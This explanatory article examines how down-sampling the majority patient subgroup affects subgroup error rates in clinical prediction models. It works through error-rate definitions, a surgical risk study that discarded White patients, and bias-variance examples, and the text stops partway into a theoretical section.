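# Down-sampling the majority subgroup when training clinical prediction models, and its effect on subgroup error rates

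## What is down-sampling of the majority subgroup, and which error rates is it meant to change?

Down-sampling the majority subgroup means randomly discarding patients from the larger subgroup, before fitting a clinical prediction model, until the subgroups are the same size. These models estimate a patient's risk of some health outcome. Medical records often include far more patients of one race, sex or age band than of another. Developers hope that down-sampling will help the model make fewer mistakes about patients in the smaller subgroup, and especially that it will miss fewer of those who have the outcome.

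### The models and their data

Clinical prediction models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease now or will develop a disease or complication later. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examine a small model called UTICalc. It estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in a feverish child under two from a handful of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the child's temperature is above 39°C.

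The model outputs a probability, but the clinician needs a decision, so someone has to choose a decision threshold, the risk at or above which the model flags the patient. UTICalc uses thresholds of 2% for taking a urine sample by catheter and 5% for starting antibiotics. By the reasoning in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a 2% threshold means accepting up to 49 unnecessary catheterisations for every infection caught. Choosing the threshold therefore requires a medical judgment about which mistake is worse, which can't be derived from statistics.

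Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to the records of 5,909 patients (the training data), and a later study checked it on 894 other women (the test data). Using separate patients matters because a model nearly always performs better on the patients it was trained on than on new ones. Of the 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, an outcome rate of 49%. Most outcomes are much rarer. For example, about 7% of feverish children under two in emergency departments have a urinary tract infection.

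Patient subgroups are rarely equal in size. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed prominent papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. In 92% of the cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, one race or ethnicity made up more than half of the study population. But the majority subgroup can make up less than half of the patients. In *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, Patel, Baum and Basu (2024) down-sampled White patients, who were about 42% of their records from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

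### The procedure

1. Set the test patients aside before discarding anyone.
2. Count the patients of each subgroup in the training data.
3. From the majority subgroup, draw as many patients as the minority has, at random and without replacement, so that no patient enters twice. Ignore the outcome when drawing. The majority's outcome rate then stays about where it was.
4. Fit the model to the reduced data in the usual way.
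5. Measure each subgroup's error rates on the test patients, with the subgroups in their natural proportions.
6. Return to step 3, make a fresh draw, and average the error rates over several draws.

*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) notes that down-sampling the majority to the minority's size leaves a fraction 2(1 − π) of the training data, where π is the majority's share of the patients. That is 40% of the data when the majority makes up 80% of patients, and only 10% when it makes up 95%.

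Step 6 is needed because a single draw may, by chance, keep an unusual set of majority patients. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) define the difference between groups as an average over random training sets for this reason, and recommend resampling when the training set is small. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) drew their subsample once per run, before training, but repeated each run five times so that the reported spread included the effect of the draw.

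Researchers sometimes down-sample the test data too. *MultiFair* (2025), which presents a method for medical classification, balanced the training, validation and test sets, drawing the majority patients with replacement. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) summarises a knee osteoarthritis study that cut 187 men to 144 to match 142 women before splitting the patients into training and test sets. Randomly discarding patients does not bias a subgroup's own miss rate in the test data, but it leaves fewer patients from whom to estimate that rate. It also means that any figure for the whole test set describes a mix of patients that differs from the clinic's.

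### The reasoning behind it

Most training methods choose the model that makes the average error over all training patients as small as possible. That average is a weighted sum:

average error = π × (majority's average error) + (1 − π) × (minority's average error)

Suppose that giving one blood test more influence on the predicted risk would lower the majority's average error by 0.01 and raise the minority's by 0.03. With an 80% majority (π = 0.8), the total changes by −0.008 + 0.006 = −0.002, so the fitted model will include the change, even though the minority loses three times as much per patient as the majority gains. Down-sampling affects this sum only by moving π to one half. The total then changes by −0.005 + 0.015 = +0.010, and the fitted model will leave the change out.

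The argument for down-sampling assumes that the subgroups conflict, so that some change to the model that improves predictions for one worsens them for the other. Down-sampling adds no information about minority patients, because their number stays the same. Where the subgroups follow the same pattern, discarding majority patients removes data that would have helped predict outcomes in both subgroups, with no benefit in return.

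### Two meanings of "balancing"

Researchers also use "balancing" and "down-sampling" for a procedure unrelated to race or sex. When an outcome is rare, they may discard patients *without the outcome* until half of the remaining patients have it. They call the patients with the rare outcome the "minority class", which a reader can easily mistake for "minority group". In one radiotherapy paper that Tseng and colleagues review, the minority class consists of 12 faulty treatment plans.

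A hypothetical training set of 8,000 White and 2,000 Black patients, in which 5% of each subgroup have the outcome, illustrates how much the procedures differ.

| Training data | White patients | Black patients | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
| After down-sampling the majority subgroup | 2,000 | 2,000 | about 5% |
| After down-sampling the common outcome | about 800 | about 200 | 50% |
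| After equalising every combination of subgroup and outcome | 200 | 200 | 50% |

Down-sampling the common outcome keeps Black patients at a fifth of the data but changes the outcome rate, and therefore the predicted risks. If half the patients in the training data have the outcome, the model will predict an average risk near 50%, even when the true average is 5%. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, balanced the outcome in ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. The models ranked patients by risk no better than before, and their predicted risks generally agreed less well with the observed outcomes. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites several other studies with the same result. These findings are not direct evidence against down-sampling a subgroup, which barely changes the overall outcome rate if the subgroups have similar rates.

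The table's last row matters when reading the machine-learning literature, where "group" can mean a combination of outcome and attribute. Idrissi and colleagues use the word this way when they distinguish subsampling large classes from subsampling large groups, so their group method balances outcome and attribute at once. This can discard most of the data. In one of their image datasets, the smallest of the four combinations has 56 pictures, so only 224 of the 4,795 pictures remain.

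Some studies use both kinds of down-sampling. Patel and colleagues down-sampled White patients to try to reduce racial bias, and separately down-sampled patients with no emergency visit or hospital stay because one of their algorithms performed poorly when the outcome was rare. When a paper reports that down-sampling helped, the first thing to check is which patients it removed.

Over-sampling and reweighting also even out the subgroups' influence, but without discarding any patients. Over-sampling repeats randomly chosen minority-subgroup patients in the training data until the subgroups are the same size. Reweighting gives minority-subgroup patients more weight in training.

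### The error rates

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 patients, 50 have the outcome. The model flags 120 patients, 30 of whom have it. The model therefore misses 20 patients with the outcome, wrongly flags 90 without it, and correctly leaves the other 860 unflagged.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total | Share of the row that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 90 | 120 | FDR = 90/120 = 75% |
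| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 | FOR = 20/880 = 2.3% |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | |
| Share of the column that is wrong | FNR = 20/50 = 40% | FPR = 90/950 = 9.5% | | |

- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flagged patients who do not have the outcome.
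- The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of unflagged patients who do have it.

Medical papers often report the complements of these error rates instead: sensitivity is 1 − FNR, specificity is 1 − FPR, positive predictive value is 1 − FDR, and negative predictive value is 1 − FOR.

FNR and FPR group patients by their true outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction, while FDR and FOR group them by whether the model flagged them, which the clinician can see. FDR and FOR also depend heavily on the outcome rate. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours, an FPR of 36%, but its FDR was 28% because almost half of the women tested had cancer. In the table, the FDR is far higher despite a far lower FPR, because only one patient in twenty has the outcome.

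Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that flagged nobody would classify 950 of 1,000 patients correctly, while the model in the table classifies 890 correctly.

All four rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it flags more patients, so the FNR falls or stays the same, and the FPR rises or stays the same. The first version of UTICalc uses a low threshold of 2% and has an FNR of about 5% and an FPR of about 65%.

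Two further measures use the predicted risks themselves. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, so dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. ADNEX underestimated risk overall, as the women had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

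Down-sampling is mainly meant to lower the minority subgroup's false negative rate, since a missed patient may go without treatment. The false positive rate comes next, because a false alarm can mean a needless catheter or operation. Down-sampling affects these rates indirectly, by changing the training data and therefore the fitted model, and it can change the error rates of both subgroups, possibly in opposite directions.

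### How an error gap can close

The FNR for subgroup *a* is the probability that a patient in *a* who has the outcome is not flagged. The error gap in FNR is the minority's rate minus the majority's. Chen and colleagues take the absolute value, which measures the size of the gap but does not show which subgroup has the higher FNR.

Suppose a model misses 40% of minority patients with the outcome and 30% of majority patients with it. The gap in false negative rate (FNR) closes if the minority's rate falls to 30%, but it also closes if the majority's rises to 40%, which only leaves more majority patients undetected. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this second case "levelling down" and argues that only a strict egalitarian, who values equality above all else, could accept it without citing some further benefit that outweighs the harm. In practice, both changes often occur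 together. Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, down-sampled White surgical patients and saw the FNR fall for Black patients and rise for White ones.

Reweighting can raise the minority's error rate rather than the majority's. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a form of reweighting that sets each patient's weight by subgroup and outcome together. In one set-up, the minority had the higher outcome rate and, before reweighting, the lower FNR. Reweighting narrowed the FNR gap from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the minority's FNR rising from 30.7% to 36.8%, or roughly 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority patients. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

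To tell whether down-sampling helped anyone, the reader needs more than the gap between subgroups. The reader needs each subgroup's FNR and FPR, with and without down-sampling, and the number of patients behind each rate. If a fifth of the 1,000 test patients above belonged to the minority and had the same 5% outcome rate, the minority's FNR would be based on only ten people, and one more missed patient would raise it by ten percentage points. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many patients and outcomes each subgroup contributes. Such reporting has been uncommon. None of the 45 prominent papers examined in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* evaluated any fairness metric.

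## What happened when White patients were down-sampled in a surgical risk model?

In November 2020, Tripathi and colleagues at Washington University in St Louis posted an early direct test of down-sampling by race. They wanted to know whether models that predict surgical complications make more mistakes about some patients than others, and why. Discarding White patients was one of several checks they ran. It lowered the false negative rate (FNR) for Black patients but raised it for White patients, so they rejected it as a remedy.

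The hospital was developing a telemedicine service in which anaesthetists follow many operations from a remote room, and the models' predicted risks would direct their attention to the patients who most needed it. If a model missed more of the Black patients who later died, the anaesthetists would give those patients less attention. The team also had the preoperative clinic in mind, where a predicted risk can help a patient choose a procedure.

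### Patients, outcomes and models

The records cover adults who had surgery with a breathing tube at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis between June 2012 and August 2016. The models predicted death within 30 days and acute kidney injury, which the team defined as a rise in blood creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL or 50% within 48 hours. The team excluded patients whose kidneys had failed before surgery from the kidney injury models.

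| | All | White | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 52,499 | 39,838 | 10,207 | 25,897 | 26,206 |
| Died within 30 days | 3.5% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Acute kidney injury | 6.3% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 4.8% |

Another 2,454 patients had some other race or none on record. Their 8.5% death rate is hard to interpret because a blank race field can mean that the patient arrived as an emergency and could not answer. The team compared only Black and White patients.

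All the predictors were facts known before the operation, such as diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and smoking. The team fed them to five algorithms:

- Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each characteristic.
- A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no splits, here up to 20 deep.
- A random forest averages many such trees, here 200.
- Gradient boosting adds up small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Here there were 200, with a single split each.
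- A neural network passes the data through layers of simple units, here two layers of 256.

The main charts show only the random forest, which performed best overall, and logistic regression, the simplest model in common use.

Because both outcomes are rare, the researchers weighted a missed death 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, and a missed kidney injury 14 times as heavily. Clinical experts chose these weights. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the underlying rule, which is to make whichever prediction has the lower expected loss. For a patient whose risk of death is *p*, not flagging has an expected loss of 25*p* and flagging has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Flagging therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 1/26, or 3.8%. For kidney injury the threshold is 1/15, or 6.7%. Both thresholds are just above the outcome rates, so a patient whose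 risk is slightly above average gets flagged.

Tripathi and colleagues also mention down-sampling in the same sentence as the costs. They seem to mean discarding patients without the outcome, since the sentence is about rare outcomes, not race. They do not report how many patients this removed.

To measure errors, the team drew 150 bootstrap samples. For each, they picked patients at random with replacement until the sample was as large as the original dataset, which left out about 37% of patients. They trained the model on the sample and tested it on the patients left out. Because each training set has fewer distinct patients than the full dataset, the researchers warn that the error rates will be somewhat too high, but they expected this to affect every comparison alike.

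### The error gaps before down-sampling

| | FNR | FPR | FDR | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Black compared with White | No difference | Modestly higher in random forest and gradient boosting | Higher in all five | No difference |
| Kidney injury, Black compared with White | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |
| Death, women compared with men | Equal | Substantially lower | About equal | Slightly lower |
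| Kidney injury, women compared with men | Markedly higher | Lower | No meaningful difference | Lower |

The widest gap was by sex. Among patients who went on to have kidney injury, all five algorithms missed a much larger share of women than of men. Women slightly outnumbered men in the data, so a shortage of female patients can't explain the gap, and the team saw no point in down-sampling by sex. But women had fewer kidney injuries, about 1,260 compared with 2,020 in men, because their rate of injury was lower.

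There was very little racial disparity to fix. Black patients had more false alarms for death in two of the algorithms, but the models missed about the same share of deaths in both subgroups. However, the dataset contains only about 276 deaths among Black patients and 1,355 among White patients. If the true FNR were 30% in both subgroups, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about six percentage points either way, so a real gap of three or four points in missed deaths could easily have gone unnoticed. For kidney injury, which is more common, chance could produce a difference of up to about four points.

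### What down-sampling removed

The researchers cut the White patients to the number of Black patients. Multiplying the subgroup sizes by the outcome rates gives the approximate cost.

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, full data | 39,838 | 10,207 | 50,045 |
| Patients, down-sampled | 10,207 | 10,207 | 20,414 |
| Deaths, full data | 1,355 | 276 | 1,630 |
| Deaths, down-sampled | 347 | 276 | 620 |
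| Kidney injuries, full data | 2,430 | 660 | 3,090 |
| Kidney injuries, down-sampled | 620 | 660 | 1,290 |

The kidney figures are rougher than the others because some patients were not included in those models. Down-sampling kept 41% of the patients and 38% of the deaths. The number of deaths matters more than the number of patients, because a model can learn what precedes death only from patients who died, and the 620 deaths that remained are few for a model with dozens of predictors. The number of deaths among Black patients stayed at 276, but each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of patients, so each model trained on only about 175 of those deaths.

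Down-sampling hardly changed the overall outcome rates in the training data. Across Black and White patients together, deaths went from 3.3% to 3.0% and kidney injuries from 6.2% to 6.3%. A large shift in the overall outcome rate therefore can't explain the changes in the error rates.

### Two accounts of the same result

In the body of the paper, Tripathi and colleagues write that making the subgroups equal in size "did not alleviate differences" and that the differences grew "in several cases". In a chart caption, they write that down-sampling reduced the FNR for Black patients but increased it for White patients, "which is not a good solution." These statements seem contradictory if one assumes that Black patients started with the higher FNR, because the changes described in the caption should then narrow the gap.

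But there was no racial gap in FNR to begin with, so moving the two rates in opposite directions opens one. Suppose the model missed 30% of deaths in each subgroup before down-sampling, and 28% among Black patients and 33% among White patients afterward. The FNR for Black patients would have fallen, and the gap would have grown from zero to five percentage points, to the disadvantage of White patients.

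A fall in Black patients' FNR combined with a rise in White patients' FNR would narrow the gap between them only under certain conditions. Let *g* be Black patients' FNR minus White patients' FNR before down-sampling, and let *d* be the fall in Black patients' FNR plus the rise in White patients' FNR. The new gap is *g* − *d*, which is smaller in size than the old one only if *g* is positive and *d* is less than 2*g*. For example, if *g* is 2 points and *d* is 5 points, the new gap is −3 points, which is larger in size than before. If *g* is near zero, almost any such change widens the gap.

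This reading fits everything the team wrote, but the paper gives no numbers showing how far the FNR fell for Black patients or in which models. The down-sampling results, including the supplementary charts for all five algorithms and all four error rates, appear only as plots, with no table of values. The supplementary captions state only what was plotted. The main caption gives one direction of change for each race without separating death from kidney injury or one algorithm from another, while the phrase "in several cases" in the text implies that the results varied.

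In this hospital's records, White patients who died outnumber Black patients who died by almost five to one, so the Black patients' FNR would have to fall by about five points for every point that the White patients' FNR rose to keep the total number of missed deaths the same. In the example above, the model would catch about 6 more of the Black patients who died and miss about 41 more of the White patients who died. Someone might accept that trade if Black patients had been at a disadvantage, but it is hard to defend when the FNR was the same in both subgroups.

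The fall for Black patients is the more interesting result, since the model had no more Black patients to learn from than before. The larger number of White patients may previously have skewed the model towards patterns that fit Black patients less well. Alternatively, the retrained model may have given Black patients higher predicted risks, so that more of them crossed the threshold. In that case, their false positive rate (FPR) would have risen too, which for deaths would have widened the one racial gap in FPR that the team had found at the start. The written results do not include the change in FPR, so it is unclear from them which happened.

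### Did sample size or differing patterns cause the gaps?

The team down-sampled with two possible explanations in mind. The first was a sample-size effect, in which the models were trained on too few Black patients to predict well for them. The second was carry-over, in which a model learns patterns from the majority that work less well in the minority. The team ran two further checks to distinguish between these explanations.

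In one analysis, they trained a separate model for each subgroup, so that nothing could carry over between subgroups. This is the limit of down-sampling White patients. Black patients make up 20% of the Black and White training data in the pooled model, 50% after down-sampling and 100% in their own model, while their number stays at 10,207. The disparities "somewhat improved", which is weak evidence for carry-over. The written results do not specify by how much, or for which outcome.

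The other check compared flexible algorithms with simple ones. The researchers expected small subgroups to harm flexible algorithms such as random forests most, because these need more data. They expected carry-over to harm simple algorithms such as logistic regression most, because these give each characteristic the same weight for everyone. The results did not clearly support either prediction. After down-sampling, logistic regression's performance varied most, although the researchers had expected the flexible algorithms to get worse. With separate models, they found no consistent difference between the random forest and logistic regression. Gradient boosting and the neural network behaved much like the random forest, with somewhat larger differences for gradient boosting and somewhat smaller ones for the neural network.

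The choice of algorithms also made this comparison harder to interpret. An earlier paper from the same hospital, *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support* (Cui, Fritz and colleagues, 2019), classed boosting with one-split trees among the additive models, which cannot represent interactions between characteristics. Such a model can't learn that, say, a high creatinine level means something different in Black and White patients. Gradient boosting of this kind is flexible in how it treats each characteristic, but like logistic regression, it can't represent the interactions that matter for carry-over. Its results resembled the random forest's, which is a reason to doubt that interactions with race explain the results.

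### Omitting or swapping race and sex

Critics often object that models of this kind treat patients differently because race or sex is among the predictors. The researchers tested this by retraining the models without the characteristic and, separately, by giving the original models the wrong value, entering a Black patient as White and a woman as a man.

Neither change removed the gaps. Leaving out race or sex narrowed the differences in FNR and widened those in FPR, both very slightly. Swapping the values did not change the sex gaps in error rates. The differences in average predicted risk between men and women also persisted, and in some cases grew.

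Other characteristics can stand in for a missing one, so deleting the sex column from this dataset removes very little information about sex. Height is strongly associated with sex, and a gynaecological operation identifies it almost perfectly. The dataset also included ideal body weight, which is calculated from sex and height.

### Comparing similar patients

To test whether the gaps arose because the subgroups differed in health or in the operations they had, the team compared patients within three bands of ASA physical status, the anaesthetists' health score: I, II–III and IV–V. Class I means a healthy patient, and class V means one who is expected to die without the operation.

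Data from healthy patients were uninformative because none died and only one in a thousand had a kidney injury. Among the sickest patients, the FNR for death was generally low, though some racial differences remained. In the middle band, it was higher for Black patients across all the algorithms. Among emergency cases in that band, White patients had the higher FPR.

This finding complicates the claim that the models missed equal shares of deaths by race. An overall FNR is an average over the risk bands, weighted by the share of deaths in each. Suppose that the model misses 10% of deaths among the sickest patients of either race, but in the middle band it misses 60% of Black deaths and 50% of White deaths. If 40% of Black deaths and 50% of White deaths fall in the middle band, and the rest are among the sickest patients, the overall FNR is 30% for both races. The equal totals would hide a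 ten-point gap among the patients whose risk is least obvious, for whom a prediction is arguably most useful. The down-sampling results are for all patients together, so they don't show whether discarding White patients helped in the one band where the study had found a higher FNR for Black patients.

The team also used propensity matching. They fitted a model that predicted a patient's race from all the other characteristics, then paired each Black patient with a White patient who had a similar predicted probability of being Black. They did the same for women and men. The matched patients should be alike in their recorded characteristics, so something else would have to explain any remaining gap.

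In the comparison by race, 2.8% of Black patients had no match, but in the comparison by sex, 69% of women had none. This was largely because many operations, such as gynaecological, prostate and breast surgery, are specific or nearly specific to one sex. The matched comparison by sex therefore covers less than a third of the women and leaves out most of these operations.

Matching greatly reduced the difference in average predicted risk between men and women, and eliminated or reversed the difference between Black and White patients. Its effect on error rates was large but inconsistent, especially by sex, and some gaps reversed direction. Tripathi and colleagues concluded that recorded differences between patients explain only part of the disparity in accuracy.

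Much of the same team found this instability again in newer data. Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic bias in machine learning based delirium prediction*, trained random forests to predict delirium, an acute state of confusion, in 12,699 surgical patients from the same hospital. The share of delirium cases the model caught was six percentage points higher among Black patients than among White patients, but ten points lower in the matched sample. Omitting the protected characteristics again made no difference to performance. The researchers did not try down-sampling, so this team has not replicated the surgical study's result.

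### Which patients gained from the model

The researchers proposed showing clinicians where the model works well instead of balancing the data. They compared a full logistic regression with a basic one that used only age, race, sex and type of surgery, roughly what a clinician takes in at a glance. They gave each patient a utility score under each model, equal to 25 times the predicted risk if the patient died and one minus the predicted risk if the patient survived. Raising the predicted risk from 10% to 30% adds 5 points for a patient who dies and subtracts 0.2 points for one who lives. A decision tree then sorted patients by how much the full model improved their score.

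For deaths, patients aged 50 to 72 gained the most, while some thoracic surgery patients did worse than under the basic model. That tree did not use sex. For kidney injury, race was a large factor and sex a smaller one, the reverse of what the error rates had suggested. A model can have equal FNRs by race at one threshold and still be more informative for one race than the other, because the utility score uses the full predicted risk, while the FNR uses only whether that risk is above or below the threshold.

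### The team's conclusions, and the limits of one study

None of the checks fully removed the sex gap in kidney injury. The researchers suggested that information missing from the records might explain it. "Surgery type" may cover a wider mix of operations in men than in women, and the data contained very little about patients' social and economic circumstances. They added that medical research in the US long struggled to include people other than White men, so the risk factors that clinics record may be the ones that matter most for White men. They recommended collecting better data and telling users where a model is weak.

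The down-sampled models were trained on a larger share of Black patients than the originals, but also on 59% fewer patients in total. The study had no third set of models trained on equally few patients in the original proportions, so we can't tell how much of the rise in the White patients' FNR came from the smaller dataset and how much from the new mix. The team also tried only an equal split, with no intermediate ratio. They do not report whether they drew a new sample of White patients for each bootstrap sample, or how down-sampling affected calibration.

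Tripathi and colleagues say they chose their inclusion criteria to match earlier reports, yet their fairness study had 52,499 patients, while Cui and colleagues had 111,890 from the same hospital and years. The rate of kidney injury is similar, at 6.1% in the larger dataset, but the death rate differs from that in the other earlier report. *Deep-learning model for predicting 30-day postoperative mortality*, by Fritz, Cui and colleagues (2019), counted 941 deaths among 95,907 patients, or 1%, whereas the fairness study had about 1,840 deaths, or 3.5%. The 1% may not be final, because the group published an update to that paper in 2020. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, by Fritz, King and colleagues (2022), gives 2.2% for a validation set drawn from about 110,000 patients. The patients in the fairness study may have been a sicker subset,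 but the paper does not explain how they were selected. If the selection worked differently for Black and White patients, it could have affected the gaps as well.

The paper is still a preprint, with one version dated 3 November 2020, and its results come from a single hospital. Relying on one hospital is common in this field. A systematic review cited in *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* examined 103 machine-learning tools for surgical care and found that researchers had validated 75% of them at one centre and only 13% on outside data. Another hospital might have a different share of Black patients, different referral patterns or a real racial gap in FNR before down-sampling, and the results depend heavily on that initial gap, as the arithmetic above shows.

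Error rates in old records also don't show what would happen to patients. In the same hospital's randomised trial of later models, reported in *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024), clinicians who saw the predictions forecast complications no better than those who did not. If clinicians' forecasts stay the same, changing a model's FNR by a few percentage points for either race may make little difference in the operating room.

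## Why can discarding majority patients help the minority, or harm it?

When Tripathi and colleagues discarded White patients, the false negative rate fell for Black patients, even though the training data contained no more Black patients than before. Discarding majority patients at random changes the mix of patients in the training data, which can help the minority, but it also leaves less data to fit, which tends to make predictions worse for everyone. The minority benefits only if the change in mix outweighs the loss of data. Both effects can be calculated for simple models.

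### The mix of patterns

Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded characteristics that the model uses, and *a* the subgroup. Among patients with the same X, the risk is an average of the subgroups' risks:

P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, a) × P(a | X)

Random discarding doesn't depend on X or Y, so it doesn't change P(Y | X, a), the risk for members of each subgroup *a* with characteristics X. It changes only P(a | X), the share of patients with those characteristics who belong to *a*.

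Suppose the majority makes up 90% of a dataset and 90% of the patients with a certain creatinine result. Among patients with that result, the risk is 10% in the majority and 20% in the minority. If a model does not use subgroup as an input, its best prediction for these patients is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. Down-sampling keeps one in nine majority patients, so each subgroup makes up half of the remaining patients with that result, and the best prediction on the remaining data rises to 15%. The prediction is then 5 percentage points too low for minority patients instead of 9, but 5 points too high for majority patients instead of 1.

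The shift is much smaller where the characteristics already largely identify the subgroup. If 90% of the patients with some other result belong to the minority, and the risks are the same as before, down-sampling raises the best prediction only from 19% to 19.9%. If both subgroups have the same risk at every X, the average is the same whatever the mix, so down-sampling has no bias to remove.

The mix also stops mattering when the subgroup is one of the characteristics and the model can use it fully, because P(a | X) is then 1 for the patient's own subgroup both before and after down-sampling. In logistic regression, using it fully requires a term for the subgroup and an interaction between the subgroup and every characteristic whose effect differs. A race term alone shifts the log-odds for all Black patients by the same amount, but the model still fits a single creatinine weight to all patients.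 If the effect of creatinine differs between subgroups, that weight depends on the mix.

A logistic regression that includes every interaction between subgroup and the other predictors, fitted without a penalty on large weights, is equivalent to a separate model for each subgroup. Discarding majority patients then leaves predictions for the minority unchanged and makes those for the majority less accurate. If the model instead shares some weights between the subgroups, and the true values of those weights are the same in both, predictions for the minority also become less accurate because fewer patients are left to estimate the shared weights.

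*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) studies problems in which the model has the correct form but the mix of cases differs between training and use. For a large set of these problems, it shows that the ordinary unweighted fit has the lowest worst-case error of any method, up to a constant factor. Reweighting works under broader conditions, including when the model's form is wrong, but it needs more data when the form is right.

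Down-sampling can help the minority even if risk follows the same pattern in both subgroups, because the model's form can be wrong. Suppose that in both subgroups risk is flat until age 60 and then rises, but most majority patients are under 60 and most minority patients are over 60. A straight line fitted to everyone will be nearly flat and will underestimate the risk of the oldest patients. Down-sampling gives older patients more influence and steepens the line. So an improvement for the minority after down-sampling does not prove that the disease works differently in that subgroup.

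### A one-number example

The trade-off is easiest to see when the model estimates only one number. A hospital has records for 200 minority and 1,800 majority patients, and wants to estimate the average of some measurement among its minority patients. The measurement has a variance of 1 within each subgroup, and the subgroup averages differ by *d*. The hospital's estimate is the plain average of whichever records it uses.

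The expected squared error of such an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is how far off the estimate is on average over many similar datasets, and variance is how much it fluctuates from one dataset to the next. In the pooled data, nine-tenths of the records come from the majority, so the bias is 0.9*d*. The variance is 1 divided by the number of records.

| Records used | Number | Bias | Variance | Squared error for the minority |
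|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2,000 | 0.9*d* | 0.0005 | 0.81*d*² + 0.0005 |
| Down-sampled | 400 | 0.5*d* | 0.0025 | 0.25*d*² + 0.0025 |
| Minority only | 200 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Down-sampling removes 0.56*d*² of squared bias and adds 0.002 of variance, so it helps the minority when *d* is above about 0.06, or 6% of the standard deviation between patients. Above 0.10, even a half share of majority records does more harm than good, and the hospital does better using the minority's records alone. Down-sampling is the best of the three choices only when *d* is between 0.06 and 0.10.

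At *d* = 0.08, inside that range, the errors are as follows.

| | All patients | Down-sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's squared error | 0.0057 | 0.0041 |
| Majority's squared error | 0.0006 | 0.0041 |
| Average over all patients | 0.0011 | 0.0041 |

Down-sampling cuts the minority's error by more than a quarter, but it raises the majority's about sevenfold and nearly quadruples the average over all patients. The gap between the subgroups' errors disappears, as it would at any value of *d*, because an equal split puts the expected estimate midway between the two subgroup averages. At *d* = 0.04, down-sampling also closes the gap, but it raises the minority's error from 0.0018 to 0.0029.

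An equal split is rarely the best one, either. In this example, the minority's error is lowest when majority records make up a share 1/(400*d*²) of the data, up to the 90% available. At *d* = 0.06 that means keeping about 455 majority patients, at 0.08 about 128, and at 0.10 about 67. Keeping exactly 200 is best only when *d* is about 0.07. The penalty for missing the optimum can be small, though: at *d* = 0.08, the best split has an error of 0.0040, against 0.0041 for the equal one. (Reweighting removes the same bias at a lower cost in variance.)

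More data lowers these limits. With ten times as many patients in each subgroup, all the variances fall tenfold, and down-sampling is the best of the three only for *d* between about 0.02 and 0.03. A smaller difference is then enough to make pooling harmful, but it is also enough to make training on the minority alone better than down-sampling.

### Models with many characteristics

The theory of down-sampling for larger models grew out of experiments with neural networks. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that very large networks did well on their worst group after subsampling. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's error was 15.1% and the average error was 11.1%. Their explanation was that a large network can rely on a shortcut that works for the majority and memorise the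 few minority cases that break it. The shortcut reduces how much the network has to memorise, but this advantage shrinks when there are fewer majority cases. The groups were combinations of outcome and attribute, so the experiments do not directly test down-sampling by race or sex.

In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues set out to explain such results mathematically. They assumed that a patient's outcome is a number that depends on the characteristics *x* through a list of weights, with a different list for each subgroup:

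minority: y = β₀·x + noise

majority: y = β₁·x + noise

The noise variance, τ², and the distribution of the characteristics are the same in both subgroups. The fitted model does not take subgroup membership as an input. The minority's error is the expected squared difference between the prediction and β₀·x.

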